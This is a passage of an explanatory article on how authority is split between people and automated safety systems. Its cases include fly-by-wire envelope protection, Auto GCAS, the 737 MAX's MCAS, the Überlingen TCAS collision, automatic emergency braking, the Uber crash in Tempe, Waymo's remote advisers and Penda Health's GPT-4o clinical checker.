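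Rogers, an A320 captain, wrote for the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, and wanted pilots to be able to override every protection in an emergency. An airliner designed for 2.5 g has a 50% safety margin, so its structure should survive about 3.8 g. A pilot about to hit a mountain would gladly use that margin. Overloading may damage the airplane, but its integrity "is more severely compromised by terrain impact", as Rogers said in a remark that Evans quotes.

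Pilots who take this view often point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it ran out of control authority, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled around 5 g during the dive, tearing off parts of the tail, and landed safely in San Francisco. John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed and never entered the dive. The official US investigation gives some support to each side. It found that the captain had relied too much on the autopilot and failed to monitor the instruments, the kind of lapse envelope protection is meant to catch. But Lauber's answer doesn't address how a pilot would recover if severe turbulence had already thrown the aircraft into a dive.

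More broadly, the pilots argue that designers can't foresee everything, so a hard limit replaces some pilot errors with design errors. Rogers describes an A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. To stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, its software blocked reverse thrust until it sensed weight on both main wheels. The aircraft skimmed on a film of water with too little weight on its wheels, and by the time the software allowed the crew to brake properly, there wasn't enough runway left. The F-16 fighter's original hard limits similarly left the pilot too little control to escape a type of stall that the designers hadn't predicted, so the only option was to eject. Engineers later added an override.

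US regulations make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. Rogers doubts that this describes someone whose commands a computer can reject.

### What the hard limit buys

Airbus's best argument for its flight protection is that it lets pilots react faster. A pilot who gets a ground proximity warning in an Airbus can pull the stick all the way back at once, without worrying about stalling the aircraft or breaking it. The software then finds the steepest safe climb. In a conventional airliner, the pilot has to pull up at a measured rate and hold the nose just short of a stall, which is hard to do while frightened.

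Some rough arithmetic shows what a second of caution costs. Suppose an airliner is descending toward flat ground at 280 knots (144 meters per second) on a 10-degree slope. If it pulls up at a load factor *n*, it follows a curve of radius

*R* = *V*² / [*g*(*n* − 1)]

where *V* is the speed and *g* here is the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft loses *R*(1 − cos 10°) of height before it levels out, which is about 70 feet at 2.5 g and 42 feet at 3.5 g. Exceeding the limit therefore saves 28 feet, whereas each second of hesitation costs 82 feet. The extra pull counts for more against a mountainside, where the aircraft has to climb steeply as well as stop descending. It counts for nothing at low speed. Below about 1.6 times its stalling speed, a wing stalls before it reaches 2.5 g, and airliners usually fly their final approach more slowly than that.

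To compare the two designs in flight, the pilots' association had its evaluation pilots fly simulated terrain escapes in a Boeing 777-300 in Seattle and an Airbus A330-200 in Toulouse. Neither design had a distinct advantage when the pilots applied a set control input, but when they had to steer to a target, they reached it faster and more consistently in the Airbus. They still preferred soft limits. Rogers calls this preference a subjective judgment, based on the chance of an emergency that the designers had not foreseen. A planned flight test could hardly settle that judgment, because its planners had to foresee every maneuver.

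Rogers also concedes that fly-by-wire might have made a difference at Cali, Colombia, where an American Airlines jet with conventional controls hit a mountain in 1995. According to calculations in the accident report, the aircraft could have passed 300 feet above the point of impact if the crew had held the best possible angle.

The association also ran simulator trials, but on limits to engine power. Airlines sometimes cap thrust to save fuel and reduce wear, and the pilot can't always lift the cap in an emergency. When the wind changed suddenly on takeoff in a 777 simulator, the aircraft lost 380 feet on average with a lower-powered engine and 200 feet with a higher-powered one. These trials compared engines rather than hard and soft limits, but they support giving pilots access to any power the engine can safely deliver.

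Rogers proposed a button on the Airbus sidestick that would allow an extra half a g with each press. Lauber objected that the extra pull could turn a near-stall into a stall, and that there was no data to base training on. For the 777, Rogers's committee suggested a compromise in which the software would treat an abrupt pull as a request for maximum performance and supply it at once, but still let the pilot pull harder if that wasn't enough. The pilot would keep the final say, and the plane would reach maximum performance almost as quickly as it would with a hard limit.

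### When the sensors are wrong

Protection seems to have prevented many accidents. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport flights between 1993 and 2008. These accidents killed 848 people, and none involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. Airbus says loss-of-control accidents fell by 89% for the latest generation of protected airliners. But neither figure settles the argument over hard limits, because Boeing's 777 also counts as a protected fly-by-wire aircraft. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways.

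The record also depends on working sensors. In 2008, the crew of an A320 off Perpignan, France, deliberately slowed down to check the stall protection. Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen in place, so their readings matched, and the software discarded the reading from the one that worked. The protection never activated, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. The next year, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The flight computers switched to a backup mode without the usual stall protection, and the copilot kept commanding the nose up until the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing everyone aboard. In both cases, the crew was the fallback and had to take over an unfamiliar task in an emergency, much as minor-league umpires had to take over when they lost the automated strike zone.

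Bad data can also make a protection act when it shouldn't. In 2008 an A330 was cruising off Western Australia when false spikes appeared in its angle-of-attack data. The software treated them as real and twice pitched the aircraft sharply down. Australia's transport safety investigators reported that at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, and that the captain's first pull on the stick seemed to have no effect.

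Rogers had complained in 1999 that Airbus crews had no simple switch for direct control, whereas the 777 has one on its overhead panel. In 2014, after another incident with blocked sensors, Europe's aviation regulator ordered a workaround for the A320 family. If the protection forces the nose down by mistake, the crew must turn off two of the three air-data units, which makes the computers drop the protection. The crew has to remember this procedure while the aircraft is diving.

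### A system that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has much narrower authority. It deals only with the danger of flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA.

The system predicts the jet's path from its position, altitude and performance, and compares that path with an onboard digital terrain map. If a crash looks likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't, it rolls the jet upright, pulls into a 5-g climb and then hands back control. Shapiro describes this process in *Point of Recovery* and recounts how a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g and dropped from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor shouted over the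 radio for him to recover, but he was unconscious, and the jet pulled up by itself with less than four seconds to spare.

The designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". So the purpose of the system comes last. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them out of attack runs would ruin missions, and pilots would probably switch it off. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that premature activations damage pilots' trust. In its own design, the predicted recovery path may approach a safety buffer above the terrain but must not enter it. If *h*(*t*) is the predicted height above the ground during a recovery and *B* is the buffer, the system should wait as long as possible while keeping

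*h*(*t*) ≥ *B*

throughout the recovery.

Waiting also helps with the harder problem of telling a deliberate dive from a pilot in trouble. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. If the jet is still diving by then, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else, so the system doesn't have to judge whether the dive was a good idea.

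The pilot can still overrule Auto GCAS. The requirements printed in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) allow the pilot to interrupt a recovery, start one manually, choose the level of protection or turn the system off. Auto GCAS must also stay inactive during landing and aerial refueling, when the jet is too slow, and whenever a part it relies on has failed. The system therefore prevails only if the pilot does nothing. Because a conscious pilot has the final say, the combat jet is a less clear example of a design in which the machine prevails than its usual description suggests.

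In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Shapiro reports that an earlier version had worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the program because of a misleading accident study that counted crashes but not hours flown. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the study in 2003, gathered the missing data and found that most deaths in fighters happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated. Auto GCAS entered service in 2014.

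It has since saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, cited in NEWSru.co.il's December report on Israel's plan to install the system, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Around 2016 the Air Force had expected it to save 10 lives and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. These figures come from the manufacturer and its customer, and counting a save requires judging what would otherwise have happened. The instructor in Shapiro's story didn't know whether the student or the system had pulled up until he watched the cockpit recording. There is little doubt, though, when a pilot is unconscious and seconds from the ground. A fuller assessment would also count the times the system pulled up unnecessarily.

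The US Navy tested a related system for its older F/A-18 Hornets from 2023 to 2025. It too warns first and takes over only when the pilot no longer has time to respond. According to NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025), the squadrons devoted 16 of their 64 test flights to checking that it would not activate unnecessarily. Automatic emergency braking in cars also takes control briefly at the last moment.

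### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also moved the aircraft without the pilot's consent, but it handled bad data and pilot resistance very differently. The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which made the nose rise too easily at high angles of attack. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

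The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. When the reading was too high, the system could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilot could move it back with a thumb switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down movements of the stabilizer. MCAS bypassed that safeguard, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

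On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee found that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and that the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault. They had an extra pilot in the cockpit and landed safely after flipping two switches that cut electric power to the stabilizer. The pilots on the fatal flight had the same override available.

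Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then reminded all 737 MAX crews about those switches. The pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines flight used them on March 10, 2019, after a sensor failed just after takeoff. By then MCAS had pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the crew couldn't turn the manual wheel that moves the stabilizer. Electric power to the stabilizer came back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS, while their American and French counterparts argued that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

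In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board identified a weakness in the original safety case. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS activation and respond correctly, but it had not tested them under the conditions they would face. Its simulator tests did not reproduce the failed sensor, which also set off a stall warning and false speed and altitude alerts.

The FAA approved a redesign in November 2020. The table compares both versions with Auto GCAS.

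| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | When a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't responded | When one sensor reads high | When both sensors read high |
| If its data are faulty | Stays inactive if it detects a failure | Acts on the faulty reading | Shuts off for the rest of the flight if the sensors disagree |
| How often it acts | Once per threatened crash, then returns control | Again and again while the reading stays high | Once each time the angle of attack gets too high |
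| How the pilot prevails | Interrupts it or turns it off | Cuts electric power to the stabilizer | Pulls back on the control column |

Comparing sensors makes a false activation much less likely, but the other changes do more to shift authority back to the pilot. MCAS now acts only once per event, so it can't wear a crew down by activating repeatedly. The FAA also required a limit on how far the system can move the stabilizer, so that the pilot can always keep control with the column alone. Pilots naturally pull back when the aircraft's nose drops unexpectedly, and that reaction is now enough without diagnosing the fault first. Pilots must also practice in a simulator before they fly the aircraft.

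### Überlingen and the order to climb

Pilots can also receive opposite instructions from a person and a machine. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. As a backup, airliners carry a *traffic collision avoidance system*, or TCAS, which monitors nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) explains that TCAS is advisory because the pilot flies the maneuver. When two aircraft with TCAS converge, their units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

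On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict. According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, he noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb.

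The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew followed the controller, who repeated his order without knowing about their TCAS instruction. The 757's crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended, and they collided less than 45 seconds after the controller's first order. All 71 people on board died, many of them children.

The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. The Tupolev's crew had reason to follow the controller, because their operations manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The investigators found that international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A near miss in Japan had already exposed the problem in January 2001, when one airliner followed a controller's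 order to descend, against its TCAS instruction, and about 100 people were hurt in the last-second evasive maneuver.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if a controller tells them to do something else, and must never maneuver in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports the instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

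The rule gives TCAS priority over the controller for those few seconds, with good reason. TCAS tracks the other aircraft directly and coordinates with its TCAS unit, while the controller sees a delayed radar picture and may not know what either crew has been told. But pilots may deviate from the instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft. Later software also got better at reversing its advice when the other crew does the opposite of what its TCAS recommends, since some crews may not follow the rule.

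## Drivers, automatic braking and self-driving cars

A car with the sensors and software to drive itself can also use them to check a human driver. Toyota Research Institute developed both uses on the same equipment. In its *Guardian* design, a person drives and makes the first decision, while the automated system monitors for likely crashes and intervenes when needed. In *Chauffeur*, the system makes the driving decisions and everyone in the car is a passenger. The finished version needs no one in the car to check the system.

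At the CES technology show in 2019, Toyota promised that its Guardian system would amplify human control rather than remove it, and compared it to the envelope control of a fighter jet. That describes ordinary driving well enough, but Guardian has the final say in the last second before a crash if it can act against the driver's input.

The car industry usually ranks automation on a scale from 0 to 5, set by the engineering body SAE International. Up to level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times. From level 3 up, the system does all the driving, at least under some conditions. Gill Pratt, chief executive of the Toyota Research Institute, placed Toyota's Guardian and Chauffeur systems on "a perpendicular axis to the levels", according to Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Takes Multi-Pronged Approach to Autonomoy*. The scale ranks how much of the driving the machine does, but Guardian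 can run software as capable as Chauffeur's while the person does all the driving.

### How a car decides to brake

Almost all new cars in the US already have a limited form of Guardian called *automatic emergency braking*, or AEB. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described Volvo's version in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash. Radar and a camera track what is ahead. If a collision looks likely, the car warns the driver, and if the driver neither brakes nor steers away, the car brakes by itself. A driver who responds to the warning in time stays in control, much like a fighter pilot with automatic ground-collision avoidance.

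How long the system can wait depends on speed. A car traveling at speed *v* that slows at a rate *a* needs a distance of

*v*² / 2*a*

to stop. At 44 mph, with the hard braking that police measured on the dry road where that crash happened, the distance is about 70 feet, which the car would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds. At 62 mph it is twice as long. To stop from the higher speed, the system has to recognize a hazard from twice as far away, when it is harder to tell whether someone at the curb is about to step out.

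The designer also has to choose how sure the system must be before it brakes. Let *p* be the chance that a crash is really coming, *H* the harm that braking would prevent, and *F* the harm from braking for nothing, for example because the car behind runs into the back. Braking is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*

This has the same form as the rule for challenging an umpire. Waiting raises *p*, because many false alarms clear on their own, but it lowers *H*, because a car that brakes late hits harder.

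US regulators are still gathering evidence on *F*. In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule requiring better automatic emergency braking on new cars by September 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains how lawsuits and a regulatory freeze then left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed pushing the deadline back to September 2031 for major carmakers. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as only a proposal, despite the title, and asks the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

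The agency says it wants the delay because the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the delay unnecessary, and found it especially confusing because the same department is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

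Twenty carmakers have met a voluntary pledge to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) to at least 95% of their new vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The pledge sets a low bar. A system qualifies if it cuts the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The federal rule would require cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Many current systems do much better than the pledge requires, but the share of cars with AEB is a poor measure of how many crashes it prevents. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said it "prevents countless crashes" but gave no estimate. Measuring that effect requires comparing similar cars with and without AEB, which gets harder as nearly every new car has it.

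### Watching a car that rarely fails

Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, reverse the roles. The car keeps its lane and slows for traffic, while the driver watches and takes over if something goes wrong. Research that the NTSB reviewed found that people, including air traffic controllers and people supervising simulated industrial plants, were very poor at this kind of monitoring. They missed more failures when failures were rare, so a more reliable system can get worse supervision.

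A driver who pays less attention to a more reliable system can cancel much of its improvement. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its driver, who has learned to expect trouble, catches 99% of them. A second system makes one every 10,000 miles, and its bored driver catches half. The first car has an uncaught mistake every 10,000 miles and the second every 20,000. The second system is a hundred times more reliable, but the car and driver together are only twice as safe.

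The NTSB found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes involving level 2 systems, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers. Two crashes can't show whether supervised driving makes roads safer overall. To find out, researchers would need to compare crash rates on similar roads with the system on and off. They would also need to separate its effect from that of AEB. A car can have both, so researchers who compared it with older cars could attribute AEB's safety benefit to the supervised system.

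### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own self-driving system. When the operator drove, Volvo's automatic emergency braking served as a backup. Switching on Uber's system turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, and the operator's job became supervising the system.

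Uber and Volvo settled which of their two systems had final authority by removing one of them. They did this because the two radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the Volvo's brakes had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle and predicts no conflict | Looking down |
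| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Calls her an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calls her a bicycle, recognizes an emergency and holds off braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
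| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer away, at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

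The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g because it worried about violent stops for false alarms. If a situation called for harder braking, the software waited one second in case the hazard proved false or the operator took over. It did not alert her to the delay. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash after that second, the software would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

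The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the wait began. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 0.86 g, if the brakes had reached full force instantly. That is more than Uber allowed but less than the 0.92 g that police found the car could reach on that road. Brakes take a moment to build force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed.

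Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The car would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did not respond, it avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was traveling at about 44 mph, close to the 43 mph maximum at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was supposed to work. But Thatcham Research, a British test center, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

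### What the operator was doing

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had driven this route 73 times with Uber's system on, and the company's cars had covered it about 50,000 times in all. Video showed that she was looking toward the bottom of the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

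The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. Vasquez looked up one second before impact, and the system's alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. One response can't establish a normal takeover time, but it suggests that she could do little in response to the later alert.

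Uber had also removed some of the support that might have kept her attentive. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second employee, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use. It fired nine and retrained the others.

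When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put the second employee back in the car and added a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's automatic emergency braking stayed on, and engineers had set rules for which system would take priority if it and Uber's software both tried to brake. Uber's software no longer waited before braking. The company reported no increase in false alarms, which makes its original worry about them look exaggerated, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

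### Who took the blame

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people hold a human responsible for an automated system's behavior that the human had little power to control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an ethnographers' organization, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

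The legal outcome in Tempe fits this description. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, and that such a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

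The case fits Elish's definition less well on the question of control, because Vasquez had far more power over the outcome than the pilots who fought MCAS on the 737 MAX. She had a clear view, working brakes and enough time, but she wasn't watching the road. Records showed that her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

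The NTSB listed Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and doing too little about complacency. It listed Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as other contributing factors. On this account, Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but Uber had built a system that depended on sustained human attention and did little to help operators stay attentive. Only Vasquez faced criminal punishment, though Uber lost its permission to test in Arizona. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits how the criminal courts divided responsibility better than it fits what Vasquez was able to do.

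### Cars that ask for advice

Waymo's robotaxis have no operator on board, so nobody has to watch a car for hours in case it fails. The car can request advice from remote staff. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car reaches an unusual arrangement of traffic cones and sends a question about which lane they close. The remote worker can look through the car's cameras, rewind the video and study a 3D picture of what the software has detected. In harder cases, the worker can propose a path. If the uncertainty remains, the car may stop, and sometimes a roadside crew has to move it.

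In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough only if few cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a blackout knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

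Suppose each request for help takes 30 seconds to answer. Seventy workers can then answer 140 requests a minute, so if 1,000 cars request help at once, the last waits about seven minutes. A car that needs help can safely stop on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars stopping together can block a city. Some robotaxis blocked one another, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that remote workers may struggle to clear such a jam if they handle each car separately. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo has since begun giving its cars more information about regional power outages.

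A few weeks later, on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

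Waymo describes such answers as advice that the car can reject. In this case, the car's next move depended on the worker's answer about whether the bus was loading. Koopman had raised a similar objection in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that a car can be "in charge" while a human still does some of the driving. The car's own assessment was correct before it requested help, but the worker's wrong answer replaced it. The car could have stayed where it was until the stop arms folded in.

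By then Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It updated its software on November 17, 2025, after earlier incidents with school buses, and recalled about 3,000 cars the next month. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts because it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after the update. One possible reason, suggested by the Austin case, is that better detection of school buses won't help if the car still defers to a person who gets it wrong.

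## Clinicians who decide with an AI second opinion

In the Austin school bus case, a car requested a person's advice and got a wrong answer. Clinics usually reverse these roles. The clinician decides, and a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots like ChatGPT, comments on the decision. The effect of this advisory check is hard to measure because many patients recover after the wrong treatment and some get worse after the right one.

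### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. In 2024 Penda gave its clinicians an AI checker that worked on request, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with one that runs automatically.

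*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes this version of AI Consult. The clinician fills in an electronic record with the patient's main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. Each time the clinician finishes a field and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

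| Color | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A check mark | Carry on |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Open the comment or ignore it |
| Red | Possible safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Acknowledge the comment, then change the decision or leave it |

Even a red alert only makes the clinician pause. The clinician keeps final authority over every diagnosis and prescription.

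Penda had trouble timing the check. It first ran the model when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward taking it back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Early versions raised too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, so Penda loosened the threshold for those alerts to keep clinicians from ignoring the pop-ups.

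### Fewer errors, once clinicians acted on the alerts

Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, after Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated the written records of a sample of visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

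Many errors remained. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. The raters agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

During the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it, a difference that could be chance. Penda also tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. For clinicians without AI Consult, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did.

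Penda then coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, so coaching may not explain the whole drop. The tenth of clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse toward the end.

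Clinicians who resolve every alert will still make mistakes that the AI misses. Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where AI Consult's final color for the treatment plan was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The color was informative, but green was weak evidence that a plan was right.

### Better decisions without measurably better outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The randomized trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

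Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% range 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. Because the range includes 1, the trial doesn't establish that AI Consult reduced failures.

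Yet the clinicians' documented decisions looked better with AI Consult. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it, and so were the odds that it contained an appropriate treatment plan.

Figures from the two Penda studies suggest how both results could hold. In the 2025 study, clinicians without the tool made treatment errors in roughly 566 of every 1,000 visits. In the trial, about 20 of every 1,000 patients had a treatment failure. Even if a treatment error lay behind every failure, only one error in 28 led to one. AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If those were as dangerous as the average error, preventing them would avoid at most

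72 ÷ 28 ≈ 2.6

failures per 1,000 patients. The trial was large enough to detect a fall of about 10 per 1,000, from 2% to 1%. Its own estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. So a worthwhile benefit may well exist that the trial was too small to confirm. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating a condition such as high blood pressure.

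Another possibility is that the AI improved the records more than the care. Reviewers who read only a record can't tell what the clinician failed to ask or write down, and AI Consult let clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes. To check for this, researchers need a reviewer who has met the patient.

### A physician who saw the same patient

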